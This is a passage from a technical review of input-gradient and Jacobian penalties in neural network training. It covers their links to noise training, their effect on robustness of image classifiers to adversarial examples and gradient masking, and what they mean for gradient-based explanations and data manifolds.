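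A similar choice arises in generative adversarial networks, where a critic learns to tell real data from generated data. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) applies a gradient penalty to the critic's raw score, before the sigmoid function that turns it into a probability. The sigmoid would shrink the gradient because its slope is at most ¼. The penalty applies at points on the lines between real and generated examples, and these points may lie off the data manifold.

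Whether b should be zero depends on what x2 is. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) discuss an input with an ordinary x1 and an extremely abnormal x2, where only x1 helped to predict the training labels. The abnormal value probably matters if x2 is a medical measurement, but the model is right to ignore it if x2 is the temperature on a distant planet. To make a model detect unfamiliar inputs, they used a penalty that pulls the squared gradient norm towards 1 instead of 0. They acknowledged that the penalty does not control sensitivity in directions perpendicular to the gradient, and that they could not fully explain why it worked.

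### Adding noise to the inputs

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that random input noise has nearly the same effect as an output-gradient penalty. Let g be the network's output and y the target, and add noise ξ to the input x, where the entries of ξ are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance η². For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

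g(x + ξ) ≈ g(x) + Σ ξ_i · ∂g/∂x_i + ½ Σ ξ_i ξ_j · ∂²g/∂x_i∂x_j.

Substituting the expansion of g(x + ξ) into the loss ½(g(x + ξ) − y)² and averaging over the noise removes the terms with a single ξ_i, because the noise has mean 0. The square of the linear term gives (η²/2)·‖∇ₓ g‖². The only other term of order η² is proportional to the error g(x) − y times the sum of the second derivatives ∂²g/∂x_i².

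That last term could be negative without limit, which would make it unusable as a penalty. Bishop observed that it drops out at the minimum. A sufficiently flexible network that minimises the squared error outputs the average target for each input, and small noise shifts this output only by an amount of order η². The average error at each input is therefore of order η², and its product with the factor η² in front is negligible. What remains is

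½(g − y)² + (η²/2) · ‖∇ₓ g‖²,

an output-gradient penalty with λ = η². In the linear toy model this is exact, and noise with variance 0.1 gives the same a = 0.909 and b = 0 as before.

For cross-entropy, Bishop obtained the squared gradient of the probability divided by p(1 − p). In the two-class example this is 0.99, between the squared loss gradient of 0.01 and the squared logit gradient of 100. If the model's probabilities are right, 1 per cent of such inputs belong to the other class, and the squared loss gradient also averages 0.99 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 9.9² = 0.99. Almost all of that penalty comes from the rare examples that the model gets confidently wrong.

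The equivalence holds only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. Two functions from the first section, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in x2, show how much the effects of the noise and the penalty can otherwise differ.

- For x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), the penalty charges 0.5 for the perpendicular derivative of 10, but actual noise raises the loss by only 0.000025.
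- For x1 + 100·x2², the penalty charges nothing for the added term, but noise raises the loss by 1.5.

The penalty controls the gradient at the data points, so it does not guarantee correct outputs a short distance away. Training with noise controls the output around those points, but noise at one scale does not guarantee that a gradient-based explanation is stable.

### Attacks and the readability of gradients

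About 25 years after double backpropagation was introduced, researchers revived it in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and on images of letters (notMNIST). They compared the loss-gradient penalty with ordinary training, with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, and with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. They chose the λ that gave the best accuracy under attack while keeping at least 97 per cent of normal validation accuracy.

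The penalised networks held up well against examples made to fool the other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better for pixel changes up to 0.3, the size used in training, while the penalty generally did better for larger changes. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples made using their own gradients, which also fooled all the other networks. Resistance to examples made using other networks is weak evidence that a function is flat, since an attacker with access to the model can use its own gradients instead.

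The other half of the work concerned explanations. Raw input gradients of image classifiers usually look like noise, and several explanation methods average them over many inputs to get a cleaner picture. Ross and Doshi-Velez objected that averaging may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, and proposed training the network to have smooth raw gradients. They judged by eye that the resulting gradients were easier to interpret than those of the other networks, but made no quantitative claim.

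They also ran a pilot study of the equal-labels penalty with 11 people. Each person saw 30 digits that an attack had altered until a network misclassified them, and named the most plausible labels. For MNIST, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label in 16.4 per cent of attacks on a penalised network, against 2.0 per cent for a normal network. For SVHN the figures were 46.3 and 40.0 per cent. People also found the penalised networks' mistakes reasonable more often (41.8 against 26.0 per cent for MNIST, and 81.5 against 63.3 per cent for SVHN), but the p-values for these differences were 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study did not include adversarially trained networks.

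If changing a "3" along its gradient produces something people read as an "8", the gradient follows the strokes that distinguish the two digits. This is some evidence that the penalty reduced the part of the gradient with no visible meaning, but it does not show that the remaining part ranks the pixels by how much they mattered to the decision.

### The finite-difference version

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replaced the second derivative calculation with a measurement. They compute the loss gradient, scale it to length 1 to get a direction d, and take a small step h along it. Then

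‖∇ₓ loss‖² ≈ ((loss(x + h·d) − loss(x)) / h)².

If training treats d as a constant, the right-hand side contains only ordinary losses, so ordinary backpropagation gives its derivatives with respect to the weights. This was about 50 per cent faster than double backpropagation on networks for CIFAR-10 and about 10 per cent faster on the smaller MNIST networks.

The approximation error is also useful because it lets the finite-difference penalty respond to nearby bends in the loss that double backpropagation cannot detect. Suppose the loss near a training point at x = 0 is x + max(0, 100x − 0.5). The exact gradient at 0 is 1. With h = 0.01, the value Finlay and Oberman used, the loss rises by 0.51, so the estimated slope is 51 and the squared estimate is 2,601. In this example, the penalty also gives a nonzero gradient to the bias that determines where the bend lies. The finite-difference penalty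 fails if the gradient at the training point is zero, because there is no direction to step in.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 compared this penalty with adversarial training that used seven attack steps per image. The penalty here was the square of the sum of absolute derivatives, which suits defence against attacks that limit the change in each pixel. The table gives percentage error rates for ReLU networks.

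| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel changes up to 2/255 | Pixel changes up to 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.06 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.15 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.10 |

The stronger penalty removed most of the errors caused by small attacks and took less than half the training time of adversarial training, but it doubled the error on unaltered images. Adversarial training on small attacks did better on every measure except training time. The penalty method also ran on ImageNet, where training took about 50 to 70 per cent longer than usual.

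### Flatter functions or hidden gradients

A network with small gradients can resist attack because its output changes little near the data, or because the gradients don't give the attacker's search a useful direction. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. It also matters for explanations, because a masked gradient is a poor guide to how the model behaves when its input changes.

Finlay and Oberman give a condition that separates the cases. Take as the loss the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the label changes when this loss reaches 0. No change of size up to ε can alter the label if

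(−loss(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ₓ loss‖ ≥ ε,

where ω(ε) is the largest error that a straight-line estimate of the loss can make within distance ε. Dividing all the scores by 10 makes the gradient ten times smaller, but it also makes the gap to 0 and the error term ten times smaller, so the condition is no easier to meet. Even a genuinely small gradient with a large gap is not enough if ω(ε) is large, as it is when the function bends sharply just beyond the data.

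Defensive distillation was a clear case of gradient masking. On MNIST and notMNIST, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the distilled networks' loss gradients were so small that they rounded to zero, which meant the attack left the images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when they attacked the distilled networks with adversarial examples made on another network.

To rule this out for their own method, Finlay and Oberman ran four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, on 1,000 images from each dataset and recorded the smallest successful change to each image. The gradient-based attack usually found it, which would be unlikely if the gradients were uninformative, but another attack did better on a significant share of images.

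In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran more such checks on CIFAR-10 networks. In an unmasked network, an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that only queries outputs, an attack of unlimited size should always succeed, and many small steps should not do far better than one large step. One network trained on single-step attacks failed, keeping 77 per cent accuracy under a single-step attack and 0 per cent under a multi-step one. Networks with a penalty on the full Jacobian passed. At the strongest setting, their accuracy was 18.5 per cent under the single-step attack, 13 per cent under the multi-step attack and 22 per cent under the attack without gradients.

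Passing showed only that the gradients were not misleading. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines several strong attacks, the three Jacobian-penalised networks kept 4 to 10 per cent accuracy. An adversarially trained network kept 27.5 per cent, with about the same accuracy on unaltered images as the most strongly penalised network. The penalty had flattened the function too little, or over too short a distance, to resist these attacks.

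Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the penalty's weakness to ReLU. They made copies of a trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and replaced the ReLU units in some of them with smooth ones. They then trained all the copies with the same loss-gradient penalty, computed by double backpropagation. The ReLU network lost much of its normal accuracy and gained hardly any robustness, while a smooth version came very close to an adversarially trained network on both measures. On ImageNet, a larger smooth model trained with the penalty reached 51.58 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12 per cent for adversarial training. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this result, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients.

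The result fits the condition above. In a smooth network the gradient changes continuously, so if it is small at a training point, it is also small close to that point. In a ReLU network the gradient can jump, and the next linear piece may be steep. The finite-difference penalty depends on the network's behaviour a short distance from the training point, which may be why Finlay and Oberman had more success with ReLU.

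A small gradient of the whole network can also coexist with large derivatives inside it, if one layer amplifies a change and a later layer cancels it. *DREG* (2026) therefore penalises the derivatives of each layer separately, and in its experiments this consistently outperformed a loss-gradient penalty. The comparison applies less directly to explanations, because an attribution to input features depends on the gradient of the whole network, which the layer-by-layer penalty controls only indirectly.

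## Penalising the full Jacobian

A penalty on the loss gradient acts on one weighted sum of the logits' input gradients, and the weights fade as the network becomes confident. A Jacobian penalty acts on every one of those gradients. It adds up the squares of all the entries of the Jacobian J, which gives the squared Frobenius norm:

‖J‖² = Σ ‖∇ₓ z_k‖², with k running over the C outputs.

In the earlier two-class example, the logit difference had a gradient of norm 10 and the correct class had a probability of 0.99. The squared norm of the loss gradient is 0.01, but the squared norm of the Jacobian is at least 50. Greater confidence alone does not reduce the Jacobian norm.

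Penalising the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation because, as Etmann notes, it amounts to C separate gradient penalties, one per output. His optimised rules save up to a third of that computation for activations such as ReLU, but the total still grows in proportion to C, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.

### Estimating the norm from one random direction

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoided this cost with a random estimate:

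1. Draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the C outputs.
2. Multiply each logit by its entry of v and add up the results, which gives a single number.
3. Compute the input gradient of that number, Jᵀv, with one backward pass.
4. Use C·‖Jᵀv‖² in place of ‖J‖², and run a second backward pass to the weights as in double backpropagation.

The estimate is right on average because the squared entries of v average 1/C and different entries are uncorrelated, so ‖Jᵀv‖² averages ‖J‖²/C. (One formula in the paper omits the factor C, but the algorithm includes it.)

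A 2 × 2 Jacobian J with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has squared Frobenius norm 9 + 16 = 25. For the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8), Jᵀv is (1.8, 3.2), so the estimate 2‖Jᵀv‖² is 2 × 13.48 = 26.96. The perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives 23.04, and the two estimates average 25. Over all directions, the estimate ranges from 18 to 32, with a standard deviation of about 5.

Hoffman and colleagues proved that the variance of a single estimate, divided by the square of the true value, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten classes, that allows an error of up to about 120 per cent on one image. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar norms reduces this to about 12 per cent. In their MNIST experiments, one random direction per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. The penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long on a small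 MNIST network and about twice as long on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used the same estimator and also found no loss of accuracy compared with the exact penalty. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) use a newer version that fills v with random signs, +1 or −1, and drops the factor C. Its error comes only from overlap between the outputs' gradients. In the diagonal example the gradients are perpendicular, so every choice of signs gives exactly 25. If two outputs have identical gradients, a single draw gives either twice the true value or zero.

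### Margins and the early results

The case for the penalty as a defence rests on the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Suppose the correct class leads another class by m in logits. Near the input the lead shrinks at a rate of at most ‖∇z_k − ∇z_j‖ per unit of distance, so a straight-line estimate of the distance is m divided by that norm. The difference between two rows of J is never longer than √2·‖J‖. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, therefore obtained

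estimated margin ≥ m / (√2·‖J‖),

where m is the smallest lead over any other class. In the diagonal example, a lead of 10 gives an estimated distance of 10/5 = 2 and a lower bound of 1.41.

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, proved a bound of the same kind without the straight-line assumption. It replaces ‖J‖ with the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector at any point within the margin. They also linked larger margins to a smaller gap between training and test error. But a training algorithm can't check every point in a neighbourhood, so they penalised the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm at the training points only.

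In their experiments the penalty improved accuracy most when data were scarce. With 1,000 MNIST training images, a convolutional network reached 96.03 per cent with the penalty and 94.00 per cent with weight decay. With 50,000 images it reached 99.35 and 99.10 per cent.

Hoffman and colleagues measured accuracy and the Jacobian norm on test images. The table gives their results with the full training sets. Dropout means randomly switching off units during training.

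| Training | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 | 4.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6 | 21.5 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 | 1.1 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1 | 1.2 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

Weight decay alone achieved much of the reduction, and the penalty made the Jacobian norm another four to seven times smaller. The reported distance an attack had to move an image grew by less, typically doubling before accuracy on unaltered images suffered much. One likely reason is that the penalty also shrinks the logits, which lowers the norm without moving any class boundary.

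On MNIST, the penalty protected better against random noise than weight decay or dropout, and better against two multi-step attacks than adversarial training did. The comparison with adversarial training favoured the penalty, because that training used single-step attacks with pixel changes of at most 0.01, while one of the test attacks could change pixels by up to 0.125. On ImageNet, in a single run for each penalty strength, the penalty helped against attacks but made no visible difference to robustness against random noise. The low accuracy that Gomes later found under AutoAttack is a better guide to how much protection the penalty gives.

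### The softmax freedom

The choice of output matters more for explanations than for robustness. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that adding one function q(x) to every logit shifts every logit gradient by ∇q without changing the probabilities or the loss. The log-probability of class k, z_k − log Σ e^(z_j), also stays the same because q cancels between the two terms. A penalty computed from the probabilities, log-probabilities or loss therefore has the same value with or without q.

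Suppose two logits have gradients (5, 0) and (−5, 0) at a point where the first class is correct and has probability 0.99. Adding 7·x1 to both logits changes the gradients to (12, 0) and (2, 0). The table gives each possible penalty before and after this change.

| Squared gradient norm of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All logits, summed | 50 | 148 |
| Average logit | 0 | 49 |
| Difference between the logits | 100 | 100 |
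| All log-probabilities, summed | 98.02 | 98.02 |
| All probabilities, summed | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To see which version a penalty on all the logits favours, write ḡ for the average of the C logit gradients g_k. Then

Σ ‖g_k‖² = C·‖ḡ‖² + Σ ‖g_k − ḡ‖².

Adding q changes only the first term, which is smallest when ∇q = −ḡ. So among all networks with the same probabilities, the penalty favours the one whose logit gradients average to zero across classes at each training point. Hoffman and colleagues and Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Jacobian of the logits, so their penalties have this effect, but Sokolić and colleagues penalised the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, which q does not change.

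Jakubovitz and Giryes also describe an earlier penalty on the differences between all pairs of logit gradients. It equals C times the second term above, so it ignores q. Subtracting the average logit from each logit and then applying the random-projection estimator would give the same penalty, up to the factor C, without computing every pair. Subtracting the average logit before computing an explanation also removes q from it.

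*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heatmaps computed from the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image and were nearly the same for every class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

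Srinivas and Fleuret also trained a network with a gradient-norm penalty on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The penalty lowered accuracy from 78.01 to 76.60 per cent. To test the gradients, they replaced the pixels ranked least relevant with the image's average colour and measured how well accuracy held up. An ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when the pixels were ranked by the penalised network's gradients than when they were ranked by its own. The penalised network's gradients are therefore unlikely to describe what is particular to the network being examined, and Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that they reflect the distribution of the data. They recommended not using logit gradients as explanations or, failing that, using them only on networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty or their own density-matching method.

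### Outputs whose gradients cancel

Penalising the gradient of the outputs' sum or average takes less compute than penalising the full Jacobian, but it misses gradients that cancel. If two outputs have gradients (10, 0) and (−10, 0), their average has gradient zero, so this simpler penalty is zero while the full penalty is 200. For a classifier's probabilities, the simpler penalty is always zero because they sum to one. For its logits, it penalises only ḡ, the part of the gradients that has no effect on the probabilities. The equal-labels penalty can also miss nonzero gradients, as in the earlier two-class example, where it was zero when both classes had a probability of 0.5.

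Li and colleagues found that the shortcut is commonly used for the critics that help train image generators. Their critic outputs a logit for each of many positions in an image, and each logit enters the loss separately. They proved that the full penalty limits the input gradient of the critic's loss on real images, while the averaged penalty allows it to be arbitrarily large. Switching to the full penalty improved their text-to-image generator's FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 12.08 to 11.03. The full penalty beat the averaged one at every strength they tried. The FID results measure image quality, so they don't show how much cancellation occurs in ordinary classifiers.

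### Penalties on layers, towards the identity and along the data

Layer-wise penalties apply the same idea to each layer's own Jacobian. *DREG* uses

(1/L) · Σ φ′(z_i)² · ‖W_i‖², summed over all units i in all L layers,

where W_i holds the incoming weights of unit i and φ′(z_i) is the slope of its activation function. In a ReLU network the slope is 1 for active units and 0 for the rest. The first-layer part is then weight decay in which each unit's strength depends on how often the unit is active. It shrinks the weights perpendicular to the data, which ordinary training leaves in place.

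The constraint is stricter than the full penalty, though. A layer that multiplies its input by 10 followed by one that multiplies by 0.1 has the same overall gradient as two layers that multiply by 1, but without the factor 1/L its penalty is 100.01 instead of 2. Hoffman and colleagues objected to layer-wise penalties for this reason, and cited reports that such penalties lowered accuracy on unaltered data. In *DREG*'s 960 training runs on small fully connected networks, however, average accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (76.70 per cent) than with dropout (76.55 per cent), a loss-gradient penalty (76.36 per cent) or no regularisation (76.27 per cent). The difference from dropout was not statistically significant, and accuracy is only indirect evidence about input gradients.

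A Jacobian of zero is the wrong target for a network that has to reproduce its input. Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, trained such a network to repair artificially damaged images, so that defects in industrial products would show up as differences between the input and the output. They added the same random noise ε to the damaged input and to the clean target. For small noise, the error then changes by (J − I)ε, where I is the identity matrix, and averaging the squared error gives the penalty

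σ² · ‖J − I‖²,

where σ² is the noise variance. A further term involving second derivatives vanishes inside each linear piece of a ReLU network. Bishop's version, with noise on the input alone, gives σ²·‖J‖².

Both penalties determine the derivatives that the data do not constrain. If all inputs lie on the line x2 = 0, a penalty towards zero makes the network erase any movement away from the line, while a penalty towards the identity makes it copy that movement to the output. Bauer and Müller's network also has to undo structured damage such as artificial scratches, so the repair task conflicts with the penalty in the directions of that damage.

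Tangent propagation, which Simard, Victorri and colleagues introduced in *Tangent Prop* (1992), constrains the Jacobian J only in chosen directions. The developer picks changes that should not affect the answer, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit, and computes the direction t in which each change moves the image. Training then penalises ‖J·t‖², the squared rate at which the outputs change in that direction.

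These directions run along the data, since a slightly rotated digit is still a digit. The method therefore penalises the tangential gradient but not the off-manifold gradient. If two pixels are always equal and t = (1, 1), the penalty on a gradient (a, b) is (a + b)², which is zero for both (0, 0) and (50, −50). A full Jacobian penalty is 5,000 for the second gradient, but it also penalises changes along the data that the task requires. Penalties on chosen directions in a network's internal representation involve a similar trade-off.

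### At the training points and between them

At a training point, a Jacobian penalty removes the part of the gradient that isn't needed to fit the data. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, studied what remains when the data are sparse, meaning that a model can change its loss on one training example without affecting the others. Near an input x, the network computes Jx + b, where J is the Jacobian and b is a constant offset. They proved that if the combined squared size of J and b is capped at each training point, then every row of J is a multiple of x in the classifier with the lowest loss.

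The two-pixel example shows why. At x = (1, 1) the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2) both contribute 4 to the output, but their squared norms are 10 and 8. The cheaper one is a multiple of x and has no off-manifold part. (Pushing the Jacobian all the way to zero would ruin accuracy.)

This optimum makes gradient maps less useful as explanations. If every row is a multiple of x, the gradient map for every class is the input image, brightened, darkened or inverted. The map has no noise, but it does not show which pixels distinguish the classes. Real networks only partly reach this state, and Walker and colleagues found that they moved further from it as data augmentation filled in the gaps between MNIST examples.

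The penalty may even make the gradient steeper between training points. Suppose two training points lie at x = −1 and x = 1, with target outputs −1 and 1. The average slope between them is 1 for any network that fits both. A straight line has slope 1 everywhere. The curve (3x − x³)/2 also fits both points and has zero slope at each of them, so it incurs a lower penalty than the line, but its slope at x = 0 is 1.5. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over in-between points like this one.

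The softmax freedom also returns away from the training points. If q has zero gradient at every training point, adding it to all the logits does not change any of these penalties, but it can change the logit gradients, and the integrated gradients of a logit, everywhere else.

Measurements suggest that the penalty's control of the Jacobian carries over better to new data of the same kind than to altered inputs. Hoffman and colleagues measured low norms on test images. Jakubovitz and Giryes compared MNIST images with versions that an attack had moved just far enough to change the label. The penalty cut the average norm from 0.14 to 0.032 on the original images and from 0.188 to 0.055 on the attacked ones, so the ratio of attacked to original norms rose from 1.3 to 1.7. A lower norm on the training data does not guarantee a lower norm on new data, however. In networks that Sokolić and colleagues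 trained without the penalty, adding layers lowered the largest Jacobian norm on the training images but raised it on the test images.

How far from the training data the penalty controls the Jacobian depends on the curvature. If the Jacobian changes by at most H per unit of distance, its norm at a distance r from a training point is at most ‖J‖ + H·r, where ‖J‖ is the norm at that point. The penalty reduces ‖J‖ but does not limit H. In a ReLU network, no finite H exists because the Jacobian jumps at the borders between linear pieces.

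## How much norm penalties shrink the gradient off the data manifold

A penalty on the norm of an output's gradient weights all input directions equally, but it shrinks the off-manifold gradient much more than the tangential gradient, because the prediction loss counteracts the penalty only along the data manifold.

The tangential and off-manifold gradients are perpendicular, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the whole gradient. Srinivas and colleagues use this to split the training objective into two parts:

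[loss + λ·‖tangential gradient‖²] + λ·‖off-manifold gradient‖².

Shrinking the tangential gradient lowers the penalty but eventually makes the predictions worse. The off-manifold gradient doesn't affect predictions for data on the manifold, so training can shrink it without increasing the loss.

The table shows this effect in the toy model with an output-gradient penalty. It lists the model's tangential derivative a and off-manifold derivative b after 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with b starting at 0.8.

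| λ | a | b | Off-manifold share of the squared gradient (%) | Error (% of the target's variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 39 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.593 | 26 | under 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.040 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0 | 83 |

At λ = 0.001, b is still large only because training stopped too early. At λ = 0.01, the penalty removes nearly all of b and barely reduces a. From λ = 1 upwards, the penalty can only shrink a, the derivative that the task needs.

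Real data vary a little in most directions. If the data have variance v in some direction and fitting them requires a slope w there, a linear model trained with a penalty of strength λ learns the slope w·v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.1, it keeps 91 per cent of the slope where the variance is 1, and 0.1 per cent where the variance is 0.0001. The penalty therefore shrinks the slope most where the variance is lowest, and it nearly removes the slope for a faint texture even if that texture identifies the class.

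### Where the argument is weak

The argument depends on a network being able to change the part of its gradient along the data and the part perpendicular to the data independently. Srinivas and colleagues state this assumption and say that they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has the effect. The assumption holds for a linear model on flat data. But on a circle, a direction perpendicular to the data at one point runs along the data at another, and a small network may have to use the same weights for both parts of the gradient. The penalty must also be on the output gradient, since a penalty on the loss gradient fades once the network fits its data.

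A gradient component perpendicular to the data manifold can even improve predictions when weight decay or something else limits the network's constant offsets. If a developer scales all images to the same length, the data lie on a sphere, and each image x is perpendicular to the sphere at x. A slope in the direction of x still adds to the output, and a limited offset can't fully replace that contribution. The best gradient that Walker and colleagues derived for sparse data is a multiple of x, so it would be entirely off-manifold on such a sphere. They also doubt that the manifold picture applies to sparse data at all, and discrete tasks such as modular addition have no continuous surface for a gradient to be tangential to.

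### Two ratios and the theorem that connects them

Srinivas and colleagues measure the split in two ways. On-manifold gradient alignment is a condition on the gradient of a single output f at a data point:

‖off-manifold gradient‖² / ‖gradient‖² ≤ ρ.

In the two-pixel example, the gradient (3, 1) has off-manifold part (1, −1), so the ratio is 2/10 = 0.2. A ratio of zero means the gradient lies in the tangent space.

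Relative off-manifold robustness is a condition on the output. Let u be random noise whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², and let u_off be its perpendicular part. The condition is

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ.

By the theorem, the two ratios are equal as σ goes to zero. As in Bishop's derivation, the average squared change in the output under small noise is σ² times the squared norm of the gradient. For u_off, this average is σ² times the squared norm of the off-manifold gradient, so σ² cancels in the ratio.

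At any realistic noise level the ratios can come apart completely. Take the two functions from the first section, with data on the line x2 = 0 and noise of standard deviation 0.1:

| Function | Ratio from the gradient | Ratio from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 100·x2² | 0 | 0.997 |
| x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2) | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The quadratic function is perfectly aligned by the gradient measure, but nearly all of its response to noise comes from the perpendicular direction. The reverse is true of the sine function. Srinivas and colleagues discuss larger noise mainly in terms of the manifold's curvature, because noise that is too large can reach another part of a curved manifold. In these examples the manifold is flat, and the theorem's equality fails because the function itself is curved.

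### The data manifold and the signal manifold

Much of the variation in real data has nothing to do with the label. In photographs of cats and dogs in random surroundings, the background varies but doesn't help tell the animals apart. Srinivas and colleagues call the pixels that carry information about the label the signal and the rest the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels in each image such that everything outside it is statistically independent of the label. The signal manifold is the surface formed by the signal alone.

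They then argue that the input gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal manifold. By Bayes' rule with equally common classes, the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for class y is

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σ p(j | x)·∇ log p(x | j), where j runs over the classes.

Suppose each gradient has two entries, the first for the animal and the second for the background. Let ∇ log p(x | cat) be (3, 2) and ∇ log p(x | dog) be (−1, 2), and let the image be a cat with probability 0.75. The formula gives (3, 2) − 0.75·(3, 2) − 0.25·(−1, 2) = (1, 0). The background entry cancels because it is the same for both classes.

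The distinction matters for gradient penalties because changing an image's background moves it along the data manifold. The training set contains images with different backgrounds, so the network learns from them to ignore the background, and the penalty only reinforces this. In directions truly perpendicular to the manifold, only the penalty shrinks the gradient.

Some tasks have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues give the examples of ordinary MNIST and of a large set of very different classes, where the background already hints at the class. In such tasks, even the best classifier's gradient may cover the whole image.

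### The measurements on CIFAR-10

To test whether training produces this pattern, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks, a small convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. They used four methods, each at many strengths:

- a penalty on the squared norm of the output gradient
- a penalty on the squared change in the output when random noise is added to the input
- training on noisy inputs with the ordinary loss (they call this randomized smoothing)
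- adversarial training with multi-step attacks of limited Euclidean length

The researchers estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. It compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to 128, which gave an estimated 128-dimensional tangent space at every data point. They moved images a fixed distance in random directions within that space or perpendicular to it, and measured how far the output vector of the network being tested moved. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

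With little or no regularisation, the networks reacted more strongly to changes perpendicular to the data manifold than to changes along it. As the penalty grew, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradient penalty, noise training and adversarial training all produced this pattern. Bishop showed that the gradient penalty and noise training are nearly equivalent, so their similarity is unsurprising, but adversarial training has no such simple link to a norm penalty.

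Srinivas and colleagues divide the results into three regimes according to how the two sensitivities behave. They give no accuracy threshold for any of the regimes.

| Regime | Where it begins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | No regularisation | High |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Off-manifold sensitivity falls below on-manifold sensitivity | Still high |
| Excessive robustness | On-manifold sensitivity starts to fall | Drops sharply |

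The pattern matches the toy model's table and confirms the prediction that shrinking the tangential gradient reduces accuracy. It also rules out the possibility that the network reduced its off-manifold sensitivity just by scaling down all its outputs, since that would have reduced on-manifold sensitivity by the same factor.

The evidence does not fully support the name "Bayes-aligned". The best possible classifier for CIFAR-10 is unknown, so Srinivas and colleagues compared the networks' gradients with a substitute. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to estimate the direction in which each image would become more probable. They then compared that direction with the gradient, using a learned measure of how similar two images look to people. As robust training got stronger, the similarity rose, peaked in the middle regime and then declined.

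On CIFAR-10, however, they summed the gradients of all ten logits before the comparison. That sum is ten times the gradient of the average logit, which has no effect on the probabilities. They found the same pattern with the gradient of a single logit, but that gradient also includes the average gradient. The similarity may therefore partly reflect how training shapes a component that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions.

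Two further experiments used adversarial training without a gradient penalty. Srinivas and colleagues measured the visual similarity, but not the two sensitivities, on ImageNet and a 64 × 64 pixel version of it. To study the signal manifold, they placed the letter "A" at random above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably. The measurement most directly relevant to norm penalties therefore comes from one dataset and one network design.

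### How much of the gradient stays off the manifold

Even in the middle regime, most of the gradient can be off-manifold. The estimated tangent space has 128 dimensions and its complement has 2,944, or 23 times as many. A random step of fixed length spreads itself over all the directions available to it, so its average squared effect is proportional to the squared gradient in that space divided by the number of dimensions. If the two sensitivities are equal, the off-manifold gradient therefore has 23 times the squared norm of the tangential one. For small steps, the relation is:

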